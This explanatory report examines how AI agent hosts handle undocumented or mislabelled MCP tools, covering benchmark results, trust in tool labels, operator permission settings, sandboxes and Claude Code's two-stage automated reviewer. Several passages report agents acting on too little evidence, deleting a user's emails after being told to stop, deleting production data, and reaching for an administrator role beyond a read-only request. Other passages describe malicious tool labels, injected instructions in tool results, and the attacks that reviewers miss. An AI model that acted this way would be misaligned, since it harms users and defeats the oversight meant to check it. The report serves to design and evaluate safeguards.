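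Agents also have to find the evidence that a model judging an action is simply given. Lin and colleagues had three combinations of model and host both judge and work through the same cases. Each judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but handled at most 52% correctly when it had to investigate and act. Agents usually went wrong before they acted. In tasks that called for a single action, they acted without the necessary evidence in 37 to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations got the action right at least 93% of the time.

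When Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, agents still acted in 47 to 54% of runs. This isn't a direct test of undocumented tools, because the record contained a fact about the task, not the tool. But it suggests that agents won't necessarily stop when they lack information they need, so the host may have to enforce any pessimistic default.

Results also vary between judgment tests. Models in SteerBench-Work allowed 1.0% of unsafe actions, while those in DelegationBench approved 20 to 59% of the actions that annotators would have held. This is probably mainly because SteerBench-Work supplies enough evidence to settle each case, while DelegationBench often leaves unclear what the user has authorised. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written rule, they decided correctly at least 97% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions.

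### When the documentation is missing

ClawsBench comes closest to testing undocumented tools, but it is an extreme case because its agents sometimes had to guess which commands existed, whereas an unlabelled MCP tool nearly always has a description. Li and colleagues had agents type commands to operate simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They ran 44 tasks with and without two aids, documentation for the services and general instructions on working safely and thoroughly. In 24 of the tasks, the agent had an opportunity to do something harmful, such as sending confidential files to an outsider.

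| Range for six models in OpenClaw | Neither aid | Both aids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 0–8% | 39–63% |
| Unsafe actions in the 24 safety tasks | 0–4% | 7–23% |
| Safety tasks completed safely | 0–2% | 26–50% |

Without either aid, 39 to 65% of runs ended within three steps. The unsafe-action rate was at most 4%, but this doesn't show good judgment, because the agents mostly couldn't find the tools or work out how to use them. They made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. Those that did find the tools went on to take unsafe actions without hesitation. The last row of the table is a better measure because it gives agents no credit for doing nothing. A study that counted only the damage prevented by a pessimistic default could be misleading in the same way.

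The comparison removes both aids at once, so it can't show the effect of documentation alone. Li and colleagues tested the aids separately for five combinations of model and host. For the more capable models, either aid alone raised completion to about 55 to 60%, so a lack of documentation didn't by itself prevent them from working. Documentation without the instructions also led to more harm, with unsafe actions in 9 to 48% of runs of the safety tasks. Adding the instructions offset much of that increase.

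## How should the source of a tool change the default?

A tool with all four safety labels can still be undocumented if the agent has no reason to believe them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, raised this problem when developers were reviewing the original proposal for labels. According to the protocol's maintainers, he thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even `title`, which only gives a tool a display name.

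As a compromise, the specification defines every label as a hint and instructs hosts to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. Each host then decides how much to rely on a label, based on the information it has about the server.

### Warnings and reassurances

A host can safely act on a label that marks a tool as destructive, whoever wrote it, because a wrong one only makes the user answer a needless prompt. A false read-only label does more harm. If the host trusts it and skips the prompt, the tool can delete files without anyone's approval. The maintainers likewise say that using a read-only label to decide whether to skip a prompt only makes sense if the host trusts the label.

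Each of the four labels has a reassuring value that a host should believe only from a trusted source:

| Reassuring value | What a host may do if it believes the label | What can happen if the label is false |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Skip the prompt | The tool changes something without approval |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Skip the warning | The tool overwrites data |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Retry after a failure | A payment goes through twice |
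| `openWorldHint: false` | Check the tool's output less closely | An attacker's text enters the session |

When a host follows MCP's pessimistic defaults, a missing label only leads to more prompts than necessary, as Nuri points out in a blog post on the labels. It can't cause the host to treat a dangerous tool as safe.

Hosmer's rule would make no difference to a host that treats tools as dangerous by default, since it would ask for confirmation whether or not a tool was labeled destructive. But a host that trusts tools by default would lose a warning. The 32 hosts without an approval step in *When Neither Side Confirms* already ignore such warnings. Acting on them does have a drawback, because a server that marked all its tools as destructive would add to confirmation fatigue.

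### How much a read-only label should reassure

How much a host should trust a read-only label depends on how often the source puts that label on destructive tools. Suppose a source offers 1,000 tools, of which 210 are destructive, in line with the 21% base rate, and it labels 60% of the harmless ones (474 tools) read-only. If it also labels 1% of its destructive tools read-only, about two of the 476 tools with the label are destructive, or 0.4%. If it mislabels 20%, 42 of the 516 tools with the label are destructive, or about 8%.

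This is an application of Bayes' rule. Let d be the share of tools that are destructive, e the share of destructive tools with a read-only label, and h the share of harmless tools with one. The chance that a tool labelled read-only is destructive is

d × e / (d × e + (1 − d) × h)

The table adds the money saved per prompt, assuming, as before, that 0.2% of calls to destructive tools do unwanted damage and that the reviewer catches every harmful call. A prompt still costs $1.

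| Destructive tools labelled read-only | Chance that a tool with the label is destructive | Saving per prompt if damage costs $5,000 | Saving per prompt if damage costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | $0.04 | $0.44 |
| 20% | 8.1% | $0.81 | $8.14 |
| 60% | 21% | $2.10 | $21.00 |

When the damage would cost $5,000, the host can skip the prompt even for a careless source that mislabels a fifth of its destructive tools. At $50,000, it should show the prompt for the careless source's tools but not for the careful source's. The source of a tool therefore matters more when a mistake would be expensive.

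These error rates are invented. The closest measurement for servers in the registry is that safe-looking labels would leave 5.4% of destructive pairs unapproved, or at least 10.6% if we include tools the search program missed. If we used these figures as error rates, the chance would be roughly 2 to 5%, though the figures also count tools falsely labelled non-destructive.

In the last row of the table, the source labels 60% of its tools read-only regardless of what the tools do, so the label carries no information and the chance stays at 21%. A host can look for signs of this. Trofimov and Novikov found that, among servers with several tools and at least one label, 76.7% used more than one combination of labels and the rest gave every tool the same combination. Uniform labels may be correct for a server that only looks things up, but if `list_reports` and `tidy_folder` are both labeled read-only,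 the developer may have used a template.

A missing label can also be informative. If the careful source leaves a tool without a read-only label, the chance that the tool is destructive rises from 21% to 40%. This inference holds only if the source labels its other tools. Afsar found that either all of a server's tools had labels or none did, so a tool with no labels at all usually comes from a developer who didn't use them, and the missing labels are no evidence about that particular tool.

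### Why the calculation fails for a malicious source

The 1% and 20% error rates are for honest mistakes. A malicious developer has a reason to label a harmful tool read-only, because the label can remove the prompt. If a source labelled all its destructive tools read-only, the label would raise the chance that a tool is destructive from 21% to 31%. Even the 31% means little, because the 21% comes from ordinary developers' tools and the 0.2% is for occasional accidents, whereas an attacker's tool might do damage on its first call.

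Even a small suspicion of malice can outweigh careful labelling. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a source is malicious and has put a read-only label on a harmful tool, and a 99% chance that it is the careful source from the example. The chance that a tool with the label is harmful then rises from 0.4% to 2.5%. Malice accounts for more than four-fifths of that risk, and more accurate labels from honest developers wouldn't reduce that part.

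Prompting the user offers little protection against a malicious server, since the user would see the same false description as the model. It would be better not to install the server, or to run it where it can't do much damage. *When Neither Side Confirms* assumes that servers are honest, so its figures can't show how common malicious labels are.

### What counts as evidence

A company that writes and runs its own server has the best evidence of where its tools come from, and it can read the code and correct wrong labels. This makes malice unlikely but doesn't prevent mistakes, and an in-house `tidy_folder` without labels could still delete files permanently. Trust in the developer is a reason to believe a read-only label, but not to assume that an unlabelled tool is read-only. The company can also use a field called `_meta` to add its own information, such as whether it keeps backups of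 deleted files. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest this field for information that matters only when one organisation runs both the server and the host, because ordinary hosts won't recognise that information.

A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose and many users who might notice a dangerous tool. But the host first has to establish that the server belongs to that publisher. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that different servers may report the same name and advises hosts not to rely on names to tell them apart. Anyone could call a server "GitHub", so the host needs to check its web address or who owns the software package.

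A listing in the official registry proves much less. Developers supply the information in their own entries, and some listed programs don't work. When Afsar tried to start 400 listed servers, 37.5% failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, and another 13.3% needed credentials. The registry gained about 195 servers a day between mid-July and late August 2026, so checking every new one by hand would take a lot of work.

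Reading the code is the most direct way to check a label, and language models can help. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, two models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and human checkers agreed with the final label for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. Security scanners seem less reliable. Afsar cites research by Chen and colleagues in which people confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from MCP scanners.

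However, a user often can't read the code that will run. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and even if its developer publishes the code, the user can't easily confirm that the machine is running that version. Servers available only remotely made up 49.7% of Afsar's August count of the registry, up from 42.6% less than six weeks earlier.

For software that runs locally, a digital signature can link a review to a particular version. It lets the host verify that the package was released by the holder of the publisher's key and has not been altered since. It is not evidence that the code is safe, because a publisher can also sign a mislabelled tool.

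A record of past use shows how a tool has behaved, but it takes many calls to rule out a rare problem. If a tool has done no harm in 100 calls, its true rate of harmful calls could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 harmless calls. The earlier calls also have to resemble the next one. `tidy_folder` may have moved files to the Trash in a hundred local folders and still permanently delete files on a network drive that has no Trash. A malicious developer could also make a tool behave well until users trust it. And many servers may not last long enough to build up a record. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of internet-facing servers disappeared within three days.

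### When the tool changes

A user or company can reasonably keep trusting a publisher after an update, but a code review or a record of past calls only applies to the version that somebody reviewed or used. When they trust a tool because of such a review or record, the host should store the version and the tool's full entry, including its description, input schema and labels. If any of these changes, the host should treat the tool as unknown until somebody approves it again.

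This works best for local software, because the host can keep running the version that somebody checked. With a remote server, the host can compare only the entries, and the code behind `tidy_folder` could change from archiving files to deleting them without any visible sign. The specification also lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions, so an administrator who reviews the list may not see the same tools as an employee's agent.

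Asking again after every change could add to confirmation fatigue, but most servers might rarely change. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of them had their descriptions rewritten in that time, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The study tracked only descriptions in the registry, though, and the servers' code may change more often.

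### Installation as a sign of trust

Most hosts use little of this evidence and, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers admit, trust whatever the user has installed. But installing a server only shows that the user wanted some of its features. Someone who installs a server to search their email hasn't necessarily considered whether its tool for deleting messages is labeled correctly.

Hosts also do little to help users consider this. In March 2026, the maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in approval prompts. The closest feature they found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

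### Proposals for better labels

In March 2026, MCP had five open proposals for new labels or related features. One of them, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, came from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. It would also label the results a tool returns, and a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall (Model Context Protocol, 2026). After an agent read private email, the host could apply stricter rules for the rest of the session. Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes a possible `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving a file to the Trash from permanently deleting it.

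Labels like these would let an honest developer tell the host more, but they would still come from the server. A dishonest developer could mark a permanent deletion as reversible as easily as read-only, so the host would still need independent evidence about the source.

The proposals have made little visible progress. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to study them, but the group can only make recommendations. The charter listed the GitHub and OpenAI proposal as a draft, along with three others. An August roadmap post by Model Context Protocol (2026) did not include trust labels among its five priority areas. None of the five proposals from March appears in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals.

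New trust labels are unlikely to appear in the next version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, due on 30 March 2027. MCP's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires every proposal for a new version to be final two and a half months before release, which means mid-January. The MCP roadmap, updated in November, leaves room for work outside the priority areas, but it also requires older proposals to have a sponsor before their next formal review.

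### Large publishers and honest mistakes

A default based on a tool's source could favour large publishers. If a host prompted for a newcomer's weather tool but not for an established company's, users might choose the company's tool just to avoid the prompts, even if the newcomer had labelled its tools more carefully. Popularity isn't good evidence of careful labelling. The search program in *When Neither Side Confirms* flagged destructive tools, and 43% of those in the 200 most popular repositories had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step, compared with 34% of those in the rest.

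Hosts can make this less unfair by accepting evidence that a small developer can also provide, such as public code, fixed versions and labels that match the code. Someone still has to review the code, but that is often a small job. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census had 11 tools, and about two of them would be destructive at the 21% base rate.

Knowing who published a tool mostly helps to rule out malice, so honest mistakes are harder to deal with. A reputable company can still mislabel its tools, and a host usually can't tell how often it does. To show with 95% confidence that a publisher mislabels less than 1% of its destructive tools, somebody would have to check about 300 of them without finding a mistake, and few publishers are likely to have that many.

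A host therefore shouldn't assume a very low error rate just because it recognises the publisher, but it can still skip some prompts if it assumes a higher rate. In the dollar example, a host that assumed a 20% error rate could rely on an honest publisher's read-only label when a mistake would cost up to about $6,000. Above that, it should ask until somebody has checked the label against the code.

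## How far should operator and user settings change the default?

Knowing who made a tool helps a host judge whether its labels are true, but not how much damage a mistake would do. If `tidy_folder` permanently deletes files, the loss is trivial when the folder holds test data and serious when it holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The operator, the person or organisation that configures the agent and chooses its tools and permissions, usually knows which of these the folder holds. Someone who installs an agent on their own laptop is both operator and user.

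### What the operator knows

In the asking rule, the operator's knowledge mostly concerns L, the loss if a call goes wrong. The operator can find out whether anyone still needs the data, whether a working backup exists, and whether customers or colleagues would be affected. A tool's description can't include any of this, because the developer writes the same description for all installations.

Anthropic used a similar distinction when it graded harm in real Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 out of 10, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The commands might look so alike that only someone who knew the system could tell them apart.

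A host can detect some of these facts itself. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit files in such folders and starting in read-only mode elsewhere. This is a sensible way to guess what users can undo, but version control only restores versions that somebody saved, and it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

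There is some evidence that facts about the environment improve decisions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to expose weaknesses, so these rates don't describe ordinary work or tools with unknown effects.

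### What the main settings do

The strictest setting removes a tool. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. Codex has lists of enabled and disabled tools for each MCP server. GitHub's MCP server turns on its tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default, and operators can add groups of tools or select single ones. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server also filters tools by the permissions of the user's access token.

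Two settings that sound alike can treat a missing label in opposite ways. GitHub's read-only mode keeps only tools labeled read-only, according to the server code quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, so unlabeled tools disappear. Codex has a setting that blocks destructive tools in connected apps, but according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, it applies to tools labeled destructive. Vaughan points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a tool that changes data but is labeled read-only would still run with that setting on.

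| Setting | What happens to an unlabelled `tidy_folder` |
|---|---|
| Claude Code deny rule for the tool | The model can't see or call it |
| A read-only mode that works like GitHub's | The server withholds it |
| Codex switch that blocks an app's destructive tools | It stays available, though Codex normally asks before a call |
| Claude Code ask rule for the tool | The user gets a prompt for every call |
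| Claude Code allow rule for the tool | It runs without a prompt |

An allow rule can remove automated review as well as the permission prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, most allow rules take effect before the automated reviewer sees the call, though auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's reviewer also skips tool calls that stay within the allowed policy. An operator who adds an allow rule for `tidy_folder` to save users some clicks may therefore also switch off the only other check on that tool.

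Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad ask rule, so an operator with an ask rule for every MCP tool would still get prompts for `get_weather`, even after allowing it by name. To get prompts only for unfamiliar tools, the operator can use manual mode, write allow rules for the tools somebody has checked, and leave the rest without a rule.

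The rules also make it easier to restrict an agent than to loosen its restrictions. A deny or ask rule can cover the tools of all MCP servers, while an allow rule has to name the server. Restrictions in a project's settings file take effect immediately, but allow rules in that file take effect only after the user trusts the folder.

Organisations can set limits that their employees can't lift. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. In the requirements, an administrator can write rules that make a command need the user's approval or forbid it, but not rules that allow it. The administrator can also list approved MCP servers, and Codex checks both the server's name and its launch command or web address. In Claude Code, if an organisation sets a connected app's tool to "ask" and the setting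 reaches the session, the user gets a prompt for every call, even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts.

These limits don't always apply. If Codex can't download an organisation's cloud-managed requirements and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. An administrator who depends on a restriction should therefore also install it on each machine. In Claude Code, a user-installed add-on can approve a call that a deny rule would block, unless the machine has managed settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

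### Does connecting a tool authorise every use of it?

Someone who connects GitHub's server to read bug reports also gets tools that can change code, because the server turns both on by default. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting, separate from connecting an account, that determines when ChatGPT may read from the account or act in it.

An agent can still draw a limited conclusion from the tools it has. If an operator connects `tidy_folder` to an agent that looks after reports, and a user asks the agent to tidy the reports folder, both probably expect it to call the tool on that folder. The fact that the operator connected the tool is no reason to call it on the parent folder as well.

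A model can infer more from a restriction than its literal wording. If an operator has blocked the command `rm`, which deletes files, the model can infer that the operator doesn't want files deleted by other means either. The host may not block those other means. Anthropic warns that a rule about a command covers only the command's usual form and isn't a security boundary around the program. A model that deleted the files with a Python script would get past the rule but defeat its purpose.

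Permissive settings are harder to interpret. A session without approval prompts may run in a sealed container with nothing valuable inside, or it may belong to a user who got tired of approving each action. The machine's name doesn't settle which is the case. Codex lets administrators apply different sandbox rules to machines with different names, but OpenAI advises them not to treat a matching name as proof of which machine it is. In the PocketOS case, the agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system. An operator who wants an agent to work freely in a test environment should tell it that the data is disposable, and should keep production credentials out of its reach so that it can't affect production data.

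Limits belong in the host's settings, because a model may not follow an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still started deleting messages from her real inbox, and it continued after she told it to stop.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies also publish guidance on how their models should treat operators. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the operator (called the "developer" in the document), then the user's. Under its September 2025 revision, models that work on their own should also stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. Even within that scope, the model should try to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

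Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, but it should examine instructions to be less cautious more closely than instructions to be more cautious. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person can cause long delays on long tasks, and it suggests making choices reversible so that work can continue. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay at that point.

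The Model Spec and the constitution would probably lead to the same behaviour in most cases. The Model Spec has the model check what the operator and user have agreed to, while the constitution relies more on the model's judgement about whether this is the moment to stop. The behaviour could differ when an operator has written "never ask for confirmation" and the agent is about to run `tidy_folder` on files with no known backup. Under the Model Spec, much depends on whether the agreed scope includes permanent deletion, whereas under the constitution the instruction itself calls for more scrutiny because it removes a safeguard. In either case, the operator still has to say whether a backup exists.

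### Do people set good rules in advance?

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this by having 113 people without software backgrounds each supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

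One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Every prompt described the action in plain language, so the experiment tested permission decisions and involved no undocumented tools.

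| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked less overreach than the group that approved every action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points after adjustment for the order and type of action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group that used rules also blocked less than the group with automated review, though that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The small saving in time could also be due to chance.

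The rules offered little protection because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see them may have been more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of this group's overreaching actions ran even when the total includes those blocked by "never" rules, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve each action. Perhaps people relaxed because they had already set rules, but participants weren't asked for their reasons. People in this group felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

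Choosing "never" more often would have helped most with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing that participants needed. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, 112 overreach actions would have run instead of 148. In other categories, participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions they needed.

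The study has some weaknesses. Nineteen of the people who set rules joined after random assignment had ended, although the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among the 16 whom Yan assigned at random. No real money or data was at stake. An administrator who sets rules for a whole company may also choose more carefully than somebody who has never used such an assistant.

A rule about consequences is also hard to apply to an undocumented tool, because the host must know that the tool deletes things before it can enforce a rule against deleting. Yan separately tested a language model that classified tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas, using a set that deliberately included ambiguous tools. In Yan's simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the model's confidence was low enough to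 trigger that check for only three of 120 tools. An operator who wants to keep `tidy_folder` from deleting anything should block it by name, or block every tool that nobody has checked.

### The same tool in three places

Suppose an operator installs `tidy_folder`, which has no labels and the description "Tidies a folder", in three places: a disposable test environment, a company's production system, and a personal mailbox, where it tidies folders of messages. The agent knows equally little about the tool in each place, so p is 0.00042 in all three, as in the first dollar example. A successful call is again worth $20 and a prompt costs $1, so only the loss differs. The amounts are invented.

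| Where the tool runs | Loss if a call does damage | Expected loss per call | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable test environment | $5 | $0.002 | Run without a prompt |
| Personal mailbox | $5,000 | $2.10 | Ask, and list the messages |
| Production system | $500,000 | $210 | Block until somebody has read the code |

In the test environment, a prompt would cost about 500 times as much as the damage it could prevent. Anthropic recommends skipping Claude Code's prompts only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent can't cause damage. Isolation matters more than whether an environment is called a test environment, because PocketOS's agent was working in one when it found a token that worked on production.

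On the production system, asking for approval isn't enough. With $210 of expected damage per call, asking makes the $20 call worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about 91% of harmful calls. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, even with clear descriptions. It would cost less to have somebody read the tool's code once and then either allow that version or remove it. If the work can't wait, the agent can run the tool on a copy of the system.

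The decision is closer for the mailbox. As in the first dollar example, asking is worthwhile if the user catches at least 48% of harmful calls. A catch rate of 60% would prevent $1.26 of damage per prompt, only $0.26 more than the prompt costs. The company that provides the mail agent can't tell which messages matter, so the mailbox's owner should make the choice. A useful prompt would list the messages and warn that the tool may delete them permanently. The company could also reduce the loss by giving the tool permission to move messages to the Trash but not to empty it.

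A setting that makes sense in one place can do harm when applied in another. When someone clicks "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code usually saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in the same repository. If that repository contains scripts for both test and production systems, a user who meant to skip the prompt only for test data may also have removed it for production.

### Who answers when a setting overrides caution?

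An operator who turns off prompts should answer for the damage the setting foreseeably permits, because they chose the setting and were best placed to know the stakes. Anthropic's constitution similarly holds operators responsible for appropriate use on their own platforms. If a host fails to apply its own settings, as Cursor did in the Plan Mode bug, its maker should answer for the failure. A developer who labels a destructive tool read-only shares the blame when someone relies on the label. Contracts and the law may divide liability differently.

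A user who approves a call should be responsible only for what the prompt made clear. If the prompt showed only `tidy_folder` and a folder name, the operator who chose to rely on it bears more of the responsibility. Good records help settle disputes over who was responsible. Codex can log whether an approval came from a user or from the configuration, but it doesn't export these logs by default.

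People can consent only to effects they could have foreseen, so a general rule allowing an undocumented tool authorises only what a reasonable person would expect from the tool's description. If the description is "Tidies a folder", that might include moving files, but not permanently deleting them.

Anthropic and OpenAI already exclude some actions from general approval. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do so has to leave the mode or run the command personally. Codex's automated reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

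A general setting shouldn't authorise an agent to permanently delete data without a backup, make payments above a stated limit, publish private information, or increase anyone's access, including its own. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before an automated reviewer stopped it. A setting that allowed "managing access" would have authorised the use of that role as well as the read-only access requested.

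These actions need an authorisation that names the action and its target, but it can be given in advance. For example, an operator could approve the nightly deletion of log files more than 90 days old from one named folder, and the agent could then delete them without asking each time.

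## What can replace a prompt for every unknown tool?

An operator can authorise a nightly deletion of old logs in advance because the action and its target are easy to name, but can't write such a rule for a tool whose effects are unclear. A confirmation prompt is only one way for the host to handle such a tool. The asking rule compares the chance of damage, the catch rate and the size of the loss with the burden of asking, and each alternative to a prompt changes at least one of these.

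| Method | What it mainly changes | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Size of the loss | The tool can reach only what the operator can afford to lose |
| Backup or undo | Size of the loss | Somebody can restore what the tool destroyed |
| Preview | Catch rate | The reviewer sees the effects before they happen |
| Approval of a whole plan | Cost of asking | One question covers many calls |
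| Automated review | Cost of asking and catch rate | A model answers instead of a person |
| Reversibility check | Chance of damage | The host blocks calls that have no known way back |

### Sandboxes, backups and undo

A sandbox suits undocumented tools because it limits the damage a tool can do even if nobody knows how the tool works. The default described in OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* lets commands change files in the project folder but not in `.git`, where the version-control system keeps saved versions. If a command deleted the rest of the project, the user could still restore anything saved there. The sandbox also blocks network access, which stops commands from uploading data but also from downloading software the project needs. Commands can still read most files on the machine, including some that may contain access keys, because programming tools depend on files outside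 the project. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within these limits.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes of stricter sandboxing, which run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a Linux sandbox with access only to the folders and network addresses the user allows. But these sandboxes take work to set up. OpenAI kept Codex's commands in the user's existing environment partly because a developer's laptop can be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox has to be reconfigured for each new capability.

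These sandboxes restrict commands on the user's own machine, so they can't restrict the code of `tidy_folder` if it runs on a remote server. A sandbox also can't make an email tool safe while keeping it useful. According to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a sandbox only separates what an agent may access from what its owner is willing to lose.

Backups also reduce the loss, but only if they work. Suppose in the first dollar example a backup restores the files nine times out of ten, which takes $50 of somebody's time. The average loss from a harmful call falls from $5,000 to $545, so a prompt about a completely unknown tool saves at most $0.23 and isn't worth its $1 cost. If the backup works only half the time, the prompt saves up to $1.06 and is just worthwhile. An operator who wants to replace prompts with a backup should therefore test it first and keep it somewhere the agent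 can't delete it, unlike PocketOS, which had backups on the same volume as its data.

### Previews and plans

A preview helps most when it shows the real effect. If `tidy_folder` could first list the files it would delete, the user could judge that list instead of the tool's name. But the server would have to offer the preview, which would be only as trustworthy as the server's labels. A trial run on a copy of the folder is better evidence, as long as the tool does the same thing on the real one.

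Programmers already preview changes through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can inspect before they take effect. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Anthropic agents that review and repair pull requests. One posts a comment after each update explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Another approves routine changes under a policy the team writes. Anthropic advises most customers to run this agent in an observe-only mode at first, which lets a team compare the agent's decisions with its own before the agent can approve anything. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share later reversed fell by more than 40%. Automated review was only part of the team's process, so it may not explain the whole improvement. Reviewers also cannot see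 a call to an undocumented tool in full, as they can a code change.

Users answer fewer prompts when they approve a whole plan at once. If a plan covers 20 calls and takes five minutes to read, reviewing it costs $5 at the earlier rate, compared with $20 for 20 separate prompts. People may also read plans more closely, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But a user who sees the step "run `tidy_folder` on the reports" can't tell from the plan whether the tool deletes anything, so their approval shouldn't cover permanent deletion. The agent would also need new approval to depart from the plan.

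### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews a call

Auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a safer choice for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but still advised running it in isolated environments. Suppose a user in this mode asks Claude Code to clean up the reports folder, and the agent writes a call to `tidy_folder`.

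Claude Code first checks whether the call can skip review. A fixed set of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, can run immediately, and so can tools the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and external tools such as `tidy_folder`.

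The reviewer is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic documented. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving a call. It also removes the results of earlier calls because they could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving this text in, the reviewer did worse on overreach. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

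The reviewer checks the call against more than twenty rules prohibiting actions such as destroying data irreversibly, weakening security or sending data to strangers. It then checks a short list of exceptions and what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

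This review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

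This design keeps the pessimistic default, because the reviewer treats a call as suspect unless the user or the second stage supplies a reason not to. But it uses extra computation instead of the user's attention. Most calls need only a one-word answer, and the second stage can reuse nearly all the processing from the first. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and Team plans for this extra computation.

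### What the two stages catch and miss

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

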